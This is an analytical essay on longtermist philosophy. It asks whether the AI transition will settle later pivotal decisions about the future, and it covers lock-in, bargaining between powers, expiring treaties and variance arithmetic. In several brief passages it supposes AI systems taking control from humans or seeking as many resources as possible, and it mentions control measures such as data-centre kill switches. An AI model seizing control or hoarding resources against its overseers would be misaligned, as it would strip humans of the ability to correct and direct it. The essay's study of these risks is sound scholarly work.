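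MacAskill also found the conclusion itself, that we live at the most influential time ever, suspicious because people tend to overrate their own times. For example, Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify China at once because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill wrote that an argument for this conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake than to be right.

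Mogensen objects to this setup. MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow, but Parfit worried that they might not. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. If *N* is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption requires the prior to be E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over all the possible futures. This can be vastly larger than 1/E(*N*), which uses the average of *N* instead.

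Suppose, as Mogensen does, that there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case *N* is 7,700, and this possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. If a trillion trillion people follow in the other 90% of cases, 1/E(*N*) is about one in a million trillion. The correct prior is more than ten trillion times as large as 1/E(*N*).

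The mathematics is right, and it defends Parfit's hinge claim against the most damaging part of MacAskill's argument. But it gives little support to the dominance claim. Nearly all the extra probability comes from futures in which nobody lives after us, and those contain no later hinges for the AI transition to dominate. If we assume that a long future does follow, the prior returns to MacAskill's value.

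A better answer for a defender of the dominance claim is that it concerns the AI transition whenever it happens. Somebody in 1600 could have accepted it without expecting to live to see the transition. Living close to the transition seems very improbable in advance, but people can check whether they do by looking at what machines can now do. Good evidence can outweigh a low prior. The chance of dealing a shuffled pack in any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, yet everyone believes the order they see on the table.

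MacAskill himself gave two reasons for thinking the present unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a given amount of money or effort is a larger share of the world's total than it would be of the total in a civilisation spread across the stars. Growth is also far too fast to last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the world would be producing 10^19 times its current output for each atom in the galaxy. If the most influential time has at least a 10% chance of falling in a burst of growth like this one, it has at least a 10% chance of falling within the present 10,000 years or so. But that period also includes many later centuries, any of which might matter more than this one.

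His view has since changed a lot. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he singled out the next five to ten years because investment in AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so progress should be unusually fast while it does. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Guive Assadi in 2026, responds to the view that effects fade over time by arguing that this century might lock in values, institutions and the distribution of resources.

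Even so, he expects the century to settle only about a third of the variance in the future's value. The change of view he described to 80,000 Hours was also mainly a retreat from reasoning by base rates. It doesn't undermine the idea that later people will know more, and may even support it. He now takes seriously the prospect that AI will produce a century's worth of technology in a decade. If moral and political understanding kept up, which he doubts, people about forty years apart might differ in that understanding as much as people today differ from a European of 1600.

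### Competition without a winner

According to option B, the winners of the AI transition have no more control over the ending than anyone else. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition among many evolving groups makes the fittest values the most common. The dominance claim fits the first process. If the second is at work, a group that wins the AI transition with uncompetitive values will lose ground until it changes or disappears.

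Hanson doubts that a takeover will happen. He argues that immortality is not enough to cause one, since biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Immortality also doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal, and software rots even though it doesn't die. The only scenario he thinks could even roughly produce a takeover is Bostrom's very sudden leap in machine intelligence, which he considers unlikely. He adds that a power that ruled the Earth would still face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

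The last point is true but irrelevant, because a billion years is long enough for the dominance claim. The examples of drifting firms and nations are also weaker than they seem. None of those institutions could reload its founders and ask what they had meant, a method that *AGI and Lock-in* proposed a year after Hanson's review. His argument about takeover is stronger, since a world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine. In such a world, it would matter whether the competition could ever end.

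Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he thinks the AI transition might not decide who can shape the later future. He lists lock-in among the weakest points in his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Technology seems able to remove several of the things that he says have kept societies changing, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and rulers' limited control over what their subjects do. It doesn't seem able to remove competition between societies, because advanced societies could still attack one another.

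Karnofsky thinks military competition might still stop if one side gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy between them, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. If none of this happens, he expects competition to fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings. He reads Hanson as describing this kind of future, in which the population grows until nearly everyone must work almost all the time to survive.

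Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future: governments lock in whatever they like, competition produces a predictable result, or events stay open, perhaps because people took steps to keep them so. He argues that if this century decides which of the three we get, it could be the most important century even if the future stays open. He may be right about importance, but that is a different claim from dominance, since people who draft a fair election law do something important without choosing who wins the elections.

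Option B also assumes that what a group wants affects how well it competes, and AI may make that false. Farming societies could displace others partly because the rivals started out roughly equal, so a modest advantage was enough. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that any new technology would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overcome an already dominant coalition with any number of loyal AI systems. It also predicts that values will constrain what AI systems do much less than they constrain what people do. A society of monks could then field as good an army as a society of conquerors, and competition would reward skill and resources without favoring particular final goals.

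Patience might be an exception. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that people who care about the future as much as the present save more, and may also have more children, so their share of wealth and population should grow even if they never persuade or coerce anyone. But patient people can want almost anything, and if people make the main decisions soon, the patient won't have had time to gain this larger share. This kind of competition might eventually determine how far ahead decision makers plan, while leaving most of their goals open.

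### Minds that think for long enough

A more optimistic reason to think the winner doesn't matter is that everyone who reflects for long enough might arrive at the same moral view and act on it. In that case, even a dictator would eventually do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill report in *Convergence and Compromise* that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this.

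There is some reason to think that people with different values could come to agree. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Over the past few centuries, opinion in much of the world has moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women. AI could also make reflection much easier. Each person might run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods.

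Moorhouse and MacAskill are unconvinced that this agreement will last. People with different goals can agree on the value of health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose, but they may disagree once everyone has plenty and must decide what to use it for. Views that are close now may also move apart later, just as two people who start from the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. Some of the agreement also came from pressure rather than thought. In 1890, while the American government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president reported a revelation forbidding it. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically, in which case the trend might end when human labour loses its value.

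Philosophy doesn't guarantee convergence either. If there are objective moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to strike most people as strange, and people may choose not to learn them or act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points have no particular reason to reach exactly the same moral views. Even two people who cared only about maximising happiness might never agree on which experiences were the happiest.

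This argument is persuasive against exact agreement, which the essay needs because it holds that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. But rough agreement would be enough to weaken the dominance claim. If reflection brought most possible winners into rough agreement, it would matter much less which of them won, even if they still disagreed about the finer points of happiness.

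*AGI and Lock-in* allows for this possibility. It grants that all philosophically ambitious institutions might eventually converge on very similar behaviour, for instance if moral truths exist and can be found. AGI could then preserve many different sets of values only for institutions that refused to pursue certain questions. Convergence would therefore depend on whether the winners were willing to keep pursuing those questions, whether or not anyone could persuade them. The AI transition might put in charge people who want to keep thinking, or people who believe they have thought enough, and in the second case C would never come about.

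### What a fixed ending would cost

Nobody knows whether the way the future turns out is already fixed, so it helps to ask how much that possibility should discourage people from trying to change it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, compares two city councils that are about to vote on a bill. One council's members are undecided, while the other's will follow the mayor, who has decided but hasn't told you which way. You give the bill even odds in both cases, but lobbying the members makes sense only in the first.

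The essay models this by taking *p* as the true chance of a good outcome and assuming that a given effort always shifts the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by the same amount. The change in *p* is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. If you are unsure what *p* is and your average estimate is *m*, the expected effect is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*p*), so for a given *m*, more uncertainty about *p* means a smaller expected effect.

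If you know that *p* is 50%, for example, the formula gives 0.25. If you think *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, your average is still 50% but the formula gives about 0.01, so the same effort achieves about 1/25 as much. Effort achieves almost nothing in the extreme case that Forethought's newsletter describes, where you give humanity a 10% chance of a great future because you are about 90% sure it is doomed and otherwise pretty sure it will succeed.

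Moorhouse doesn't think the real situation is that extreme. Humanity isn't obviously heading towards a narrow world government, but it is hardly well organised either, and to him it looks like a civilisation that could go either way. His best guess is that uncertainty about the true chance of a great future, including the possibility that the outcome is already fixed, cuts the expected effect of working towards one by about 60%. He found this reduction strikingly small. The model assumes that effort moves the log-odds equally whatever the starting point, and it measures how good the future is, not who controls it.

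## The case for using the transition to keep later decisions open

Someone can believe that the AI transition will have great influence over later pivotal decisions and conclude that the best use of that influence is to leave those decisions open. MacAskill usually takes this view. If people today know too little to divide up the stars, they should leave the decision to later people who know more, and try to make sure they will be free to make it.

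### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a halfway stage at which society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He thinks people can say what would help a society find an excellent future without being able to describe one, just as lost walkers know to climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

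MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means choosing an ideal society and heading for it. Many of the utopias proposed since Plato's *Republic* look horrible to modern readers, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. He has more sympathy for solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. But this approach doesn't help much when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can make wiser decisions.

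MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia requires includes things that would help a society whatever it wanted, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The other requirements concern how a society chooses its direction. Many different futures have to remain possible. People need the ability and the desire to reflect on their values, and public debate has to favour better arguments over time. Decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. The arrangement must also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, so even an open society needs some entrenched rules.

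He and Toby Ord used to promote a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from disaster and could work out what a good future would be. He now treats this as one possible viatopia, and thinks it might not take long with superintelligent help.

A copy of the essay with footnotes and readers' comments, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026), defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of a worthless one would just qualify. The definition doesn't require openness, so a dictatorship that was likely to choose well could also qualify, unless a future reached by seizing power can't be near-best, a possibility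 MacAskill allows. Under this definition, openness is a means to a good future, and the case for it depends on how little anyone now knows.

David Mathers, a commenter, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The example of the lost walkers is a partial answer, since some steps are useful for many destinations. Mathers also pointed out that the list doesn't mention concentration of power. The omission is odd because MacAskill's other work treats preventing autocracy as one of the main ways to keep options open.

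Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a harder problem, which is that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks most people lack the mental capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and suspects that a solution would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without such a breakthrough, whoever designs a process to let the better arguments win has to decide what counts as better, and that decision could determine much of the outcome.

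### What can wait for superintelligence

One objection is that people today should work only on alignment. The argument is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other preparation will matter, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than we can.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today is useful only until AI can do the searching, because AI will then find far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly leave nanotechnology and tools for reshaping human preferences until later, since both will probably arrive late in the period of rapid progress, but they would like a few people to start building expertise now.

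Other problems will arise before superintelligence can help solve them. AI may be able to help a group seize control of a country well before it reaches superintelligence. If the group succeeds, it will also control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is surely easier with help from powerful humans.

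Other problems arrive late, but people have to act on them early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Superintelligence may not speed up treaty negotiations much. Politicians and chief executives hold office for years, so the people in charge when AI takes off may have got their jobs well before anyone saw it coming.

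People may also become less willing to act. Today, nearly everyone in the United States might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

When help would come too late, another option is to delay the problem. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for a while, which would give them time to ask superintelligence how to govern space. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggests that any new space law include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Restrictions on claiming resources in space could take effect only when an intelligence explosion began, or when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Few governments take rapid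 space settlement seriously yet, so it is hard to start a proper debate, but hardly anyone would object to the clause.

Slowing AI down would delay many decisions at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill thinks the leaders of the United States and China would probably prefer to avoid an extremely fast transition, since people at the top have little reason to gamble on a new world order. But each would be tempted to race ahead in secret while the other went slowly.

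This is a convincing answer to the idea that only alignment matters. It also means that keeping the future open requires deciding a good deal. A ban on probes stops whoever would have launched first, and a rule against coups restricts people who might want to stage one. People who want an open future still have to get such restrictions adopted while they have the power to do so.

### Agreements with an expiry date

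MacAskill's most practical proposal is that new laws and institutions should explicitly lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless a fresh vote renews them. He cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because "The earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill suggests that the period could be measured in computation instead of years, which makes sense if AI changes the pace of history. If a century's progress took only a decade, 19 calendar years would contain about 190 years' worth of progress.

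His main precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

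Talks on definitive agreements began in February 1969, about five years after the interim ones. The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Over the next few years, Intelsat also took over management from COMSAT, the private company that the American government had set up to run the system.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology. The interim agreement let them accept poor terms for a while because it guaranteed them a part in writing the definitive agreements. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans were willing to give up some later influence in return for a quick success in the space race and the power to make early technical decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

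MacAskill proposes something similar in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In his draft treaty, a coalition of democracies would build AGI together under interim rules and would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* also recommends a time-limited arrangement, because if the project turned into a world government, its founders would have written something like a world constitution.

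The Europeans signed because they expected to become stronger, but AGI could weaken whoever is behind. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if its dominance is growing. Its partners would also have less reason to sign, because a promise to renegotiate would be worth little if they had nothing to bargain with by then.

MacAskill's draft gives the United States 52% of the equity and a proportional share of the votes. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could block any amendment it disliked. To guard against the United States taking over the project, every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The founders would also split the encrypted AI models among themselves, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to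 unlock them. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the weaker partners only while the strongest one can't build a replacement. The AI transition may well concentrate power, and an expiry date works best when power is spreading out.

### Bargains that depend on ignorance

Moorhouse shares the aim of keeping the future open, but he thinks supporters of waiting tend to miss one of its drawbacks. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), he argues that some good bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Similarly, you and an insurer can both gain from a policy on your house before lightning strikes it, but not after.

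In his main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

Moorhouse assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The utility of *r* units is then log₁₀(*r*). Winning 10,000 units is worth 4 and being left with 1 unit is worth 0, so an even gamble between them has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and an equal split would give each of them 5,000.

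If one side's chance of winning is *p*, its gamble has an expected utility of 4*p*, which is as good as a sure 10^(4*p*) units. Half the resources have a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, so the leader will refuse an equal split once 4*p* exceeds 3.7, at a *p* of about 92%. The weaker side would still gladly accept half. Some deal remains possible at any odds short of certainty, but its terms become more lopsided as the leader's chance of winning rises.

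| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year everyone will know that one side, equally likely to be either, has a 95% chance of winning. If the powers wait, they can no longer agree on an equal split, and the surplus left to bargain over falls from 9,800 units to 3,688. Moorhouse shows that, in his model, new information can never increase the surplus on average, because the powers' best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds and the surplus curves downwards on both sides of its peak at 50%. A rule that put off every big agreement until people were wiser would lose these gains.

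The numbers depend heavily on the assumption about utility. A power that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to prefer the split. Most governments are probably closer to Moorhouse's assumption, since they care a great deal about not losing everything. But a movement that wanted the whole universe to follow its ideals, or an AI that wanted as many resources as possible, might not be.

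Private individuals could also make early deals. Someone who mainly wants a secure income could promise part of any future claim on the stars to someone more willing to take risks, in return for a guaranteed minimum if no such claims appear. People could also bet on moral questions. Someone who would value resources much more if moral realism were true could agree to receive money if it proves true and pay if it proves false. An AI that both sides trust could judge the outcome.

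Moorhouse takes seriously the main worry, that people would sign away claims of enormous value before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became very rich. Someone who sold a claim on the stars might be unable to earn enough to buy it back, because human labour may be worth very little by then.

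He suggests several safeguards. The law could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim. Judges helped by AI could cancel deals that were plainly foolish when made. Early deals could also cover only who owns resources, not how the owners use them. That would suit two great powers quite well, because they could divide the resources early and leave later, better-informed people to decide how to use them. It would do less for everyone outside the deal, though having two independent powers would at least let people compare two systems.

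### Making the bargain hold

Enforcement is the hard part. Once a power is confident that it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to break the agreement. Sanctions and a damaged reputation usually help hold treaties together, but they are unlikely to deter a country about to dominate all the others.

Moorhouse considers having the two powers grow in step, with each ready to retaliate if the other pulls ahead. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked a little like this, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable and neither could safely attack. Such an arrangement works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single act of cheating is decisive. But a country might be able to secretly build the key technologies for pulling far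 ahead.

The powers could also leave enforcement to AI systems, through MacAskill's self-enforcing treaty or a joint military force under AI control, if they could find a way to check those systems. More slowly, they could merge functions until neither side can manage alone, as European countries did with trade policy and many did with their currencies. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, but he is more hopeful than not. He worries that leaders might find the most promising methods too strange to trust.

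An expiry date could make a resource-sharing agreement easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one power is much stronger when the agreement expires, it can dictate the new terms, and most of the benefit of having agreed early is lost. If both sides expect this, they may race to be the stronger one, and the agreement could collapse before it expires. So MacAskill's advice to make new commitments temporary is good for rules that people may later want to correct, but it could ruin an agreement meant to protect whichever side ends up weaker.

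### Getting a say in time

If bargaining power is about to shift, countries that expect to lose it should use it now. MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan host essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. The factories and equipment take a long time to build, so these countries would have considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. AI researchers are in a similar position. They could refuse to work for reckless companies, but this threat will be much less effective once AI can do their jobs.

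On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would commit countries to making sure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that elected governments must shape AI's future and warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

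The politics look difficult. In September 2026 the G20 backed the Carolina Principles, part of an American push to avoid creating new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Afterwards Henna Virkkunen, a senior European Commission official, called for close coordination on threats such as attacks by rogue AI models, but admitted that so many countries do not easily agree, according to Bloomberg's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs American and Chinese support. The divide between those two countries has been widening, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

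The compact's four commitments are about keeping AI safe and under human control. If Burnham succeeds, they would help prevent AI systems from taking the later decisions away from people, but they don't cover how countries would share power or resources after the transition. On Moorhouse's reasoning, an agreement on sharing will become harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clearer.

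## Whether coming first means having the most influence

Much of the appeal of the dominance claim comes from timing. Mogensen sums up the general idea with George Orwell's slogan "Who controls the past controls the future." The AI transition will happen before the conference on the stars, so what people do in the transition can affect the conference, but not the other way round.

Coming before later decisions about the future doesn't show that the AI transition will have the most influence over them, because the invention of writing and the fall of Rome will have come before them too. If coming earlier were enough, the first human action would be the most influential, and the AI transition would be fairly minor.

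Coming earlier gives people some advantage, because they have more future lives to affect. But MacAskill points out in a footnote that if trillions of people are going to live, the first has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the person halfway through. A factor of two is far too small to support the claim that one period settles most of what follows, so whatever makes the AI transition special must be something that happens during it.

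### The Founding Fathers' long shot

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that the American Founding Fathers may turn out to have made some of their values last for an extremely long time. The liberal ideas they wrote into the Constitution have survived for about 250 years, in a modified but recognisable form, while the United States has become far more powerful. If the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on the same ideas, a few dozen men from the eighteenth century will have steered the long-term future in roughly the direction they wanted.

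The economist Philip Trammell told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*, that the American founder John Adams expected that the institutions he was helping to set up would govern a large part of the world for thousands of years.

Although the US Constitution came long before the AI transition, its influence on the distant future depends on many later events that the founders couldn't foresee, including the outcome of the Civil War, where the computer industry grew up, and who wins the AI race. If China wins it, the same Constitution will probably have much less effect on the distant future. In 1787 the Constitution was unlikely to have a large effect that far ahead, and the AI transition will do a lot to decide whether it does.

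A sceptic can apply the same argument to the AI transition. Perhaps it also only makes some outcomes more likely, and the conference on the stars will decide whether they happen.

So the dominance claim needs a premise that sets the transition apart from both Philadelphia and the conference, namely that the range of long-run outcomes with a real chance of happening narrows sharply during the transition and that people can reopen little of it afterwards. The range hardly narrowed in 1787, since almost anything could still happen to the new country. If the premise is true, little of the range is left to narrow by the time of the conference.

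Sharply narrowing the options for the future isn't enough if the effect doesn't last. At the height of Akhenaten's reign, the question of which gods to worship might have seemed closed to an Egyptian, but it reopened soon after he died. A lasting effect isn't enough either if it is limited in scope. Trammell gives the example of early Christian councils that considered whether converts had to be circumcised. Their answer has affected billions of people over nearly 2,000 years, but it left almost everything else about the future open.

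By this test, the conference is a serious rival to the AI transition. If star systems are easy to defend, MacAskill expects the first division of them to last by default. Owners might trade some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. The conference could therefore narrow the range of possible futures the most, unless the choice of delegates has already settled what they will decide.

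In 2022 MacAskill drew the Value Lock-In view as a graph on which nearly all influentialness falls in a single spike at about the present. He added in a footnote that this was an approximation, since earlier moments could also be very influential if they gave people a chance to prevent extinction or to shape the values of those alive at the lock-in. The founders were in that situation, and so is everyone else alive before the transition. A teacher who changed how a future head of an AI company thinks about power could have had more effect than most people who now work on AI policy. The teacher would still have influenced the later future by affecting the transition, so the example doesn't count against the dominance claim, but it means that people who accept the claim needn't wait for the transition before they act.

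It is also hard to say when the narrowing would start. A world government that was very likely to last ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could then be a seizure of power that looked ordinary at the time, years before any AI was able to enforce a constitution.

### Who acts and what they do

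People who say that the AI transition "decides" a later hinge may mean quite different things:

- The transition picks who acts at the later hinge.
- The transition picks what those people or AI systems do there.
- People today can predictably steer the transition towards a better result at the later hinge.

If a dictator takes over the world during the transition, his later actions may still be undecided, because he could give up power or think hard about his values. MacAskill allows for this, though he thinks such reflection is less likely under a dictator, who never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him. Someone who saw the takeover coming but knew nothing about the rival candidates also wouldn't know which of them to oppose.

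A little probability theory shows how large the gap between picking the actor and picking the act can be. Suppose that group A and group B are equally likely to win the transition, and that the later hinge will go either well, which counts as 1, or badly, which counts as 0. Write *W* for the winner and *H* for how the hinge goes. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty about *H* into two parts:

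Var(*H*) = Var(E[*H* | *W*]) + E[Var(*H* | *W*)]

The first part measures how much the expected result depends on who wins. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once you know who won.

If A would succeed 90% of the time and B 10%, the overall chance of success is 50%, and the variance of *H* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning who won moves your estimate up or down by 0.4, so the winner's identity explains 0.4² = 0.16 of that variance, or 64%. If A would succeed 60% of the time and B 40%, the transition still determines the winner just as completely, but learning who won moves your estimate by only 0.1, so the winner's identity explains 0.01/0.25, or 4%, of the variance.

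| Chance of a good result if A wins | Chance of a good result if B wins | Share of the variance that the winner explains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 79% | 21% | 34% |
| 85% | 15% | 49% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 96% |

In each row, the share of the variance that the winner explains is the square of the gap between the two groups, so it stays small until the gap is very large. The share passes one half only when the gap is more than about 71 percentage points, which is roughly what the word "most" in the dominance claim would require here.

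MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century corresponds to the row with 79% and 21%. The match is loose, since his figure covers everything that happens in the century, and the value of the whole future doesn't depend on a single hinge with two results. But the comparison shows that a third is a lot, because almost anyone who cared about the later hinge would think it hugely important to have a 79% chance of success instead of a 21% chance. This century could also account for a third of the variance while no later century accounts for more than a thousandth. It would then be by far the most important century left, but it would leave most of what follows unsettled.

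The same arithmetic answers the objection that every event influences later ones. To include the American founding in the model, suppose that before 1787 the later hinge had a 50% chance of going well, and that the Constitution was equally likely to succeed, which would raise the chance to 55%, or fail, which would lower it to 45%. The AI transition then moves the chance to either 90% or 10%, and later events determine the outcome. The founding accounts for 1% of the variance in the outcome, the transition for 63%, and later events for 36%. Each period's share depends only on how much the odds change during it, so the founding's share is no larger for coming first.

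Later people may not be free to choose all of the remaining 36%, or all of the two-thirds that MacAskill's estimate leaves over. Some of it may be luck, such as whether they run into aliens. Some may depend on facts that already hold but that nobody knows, such as whether a star system is easier to defend than to capture.

Some of the remainder may also come from the transition, because "who won" describes it only very roughly. Suppose the winner builds an AI that then runs everything, and the later hinge goes well if the AI is careful and badly if it is reckless. Group A builds a careful AI 60% of the time and group B 40% of the time. The winner's identity still explains only 4% of the variance in how the hinge goes, but the winner and the character of its AI together explain all of it, so later people decide nothing.

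### Knowing which way to push

Even if a great deal depends on who wins, a donor who wants to help has to know which side to back. In the case where A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%, raising A's chance of winning by one percentage point raises the chance of a good result by 0.8 points. If the donor is only 60% sure which group is better, the expected gain from backing their favourite falls to 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.16 points. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, a donor who is certain which group is better can expect a gain of 0.2 points. So an unsure donor can do less good in a transition whose winner explains 64% of the variance than a well-informed donor can in one whose winner explains 4%.

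In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell similarly says that at a turning point, people must be able to change the outcome and predict how their actions will change it. A butterfly whose wings set off a storm therefore doesn't count. MacAskill adds that influence depends on who you are as well as when you live. A farmer in the Central African Republic might live through the most influential time in history and have no way of affecting what happens.

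The speed that makes the AI transition so important may also make it hard to steer. MacAskill noted in 2022 that long-term projects are easier to run in a stable world. Such projects are also likely to be neglected in a stable world because most people care mainly about their own lifetimes, which leaves cheap opportunities for patient donors. During very rapid change, anyone making a fifty-year plan has to guess which technologies will exist in five years.

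MacAskill has a good reply to people who think that nobody can predictably improve the long-term future except by preventing extinction or an AI takeover. An AI that took control from humans would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who says this would be worse than a human civilisation is already comparing two futures that each contain a civilisation. MacAskill sees no strong reason why people could make that judgement but not judge whether a world dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

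MacAskill is right that the two judgements are of the same kind, but people can still be much more confident of one than of the other. He accepts that human-run futures may be far more like each other than like AI-run ones. Someone who believes this could reasonably think that effort is best aimed at preventing an AI takeover, whichever country is ahead.

### Acting through other people

Mogensen's slogan about controlling the past comes from his discussion of how later people could be more influential than earlier ones, as MacAskill thinks they are, when earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round. Mogensen's answer is that MacAskill's definition of influentialness leaves out what people could do by investing. MacAskill uses "investment" to cover both buying shares and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Whatever people in 1600 could have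 achieved by changing the opportunities, abilities and aims of people today seems to count as investment in this sense, so it adds nothing to their own influentialness.

According to the dominance claim, the AI transition matters so much because it selects the people who act later. But selecting them is a way of having influence through later people, so it also looks like investment. If it is, selecting them doesn't make the transition influential, even though it makes the transition dominant.

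MacAskill doesn't seem to want this result. He called the chance to shape lasting values an exception to the poor opportunities of 1600, and he seemed to count it as direct spending. Mogensen wonders why anyone would draw the line there. It would be strange to count persuading people to oppose judicial torture as spending but persuading them to become altruists as investment.

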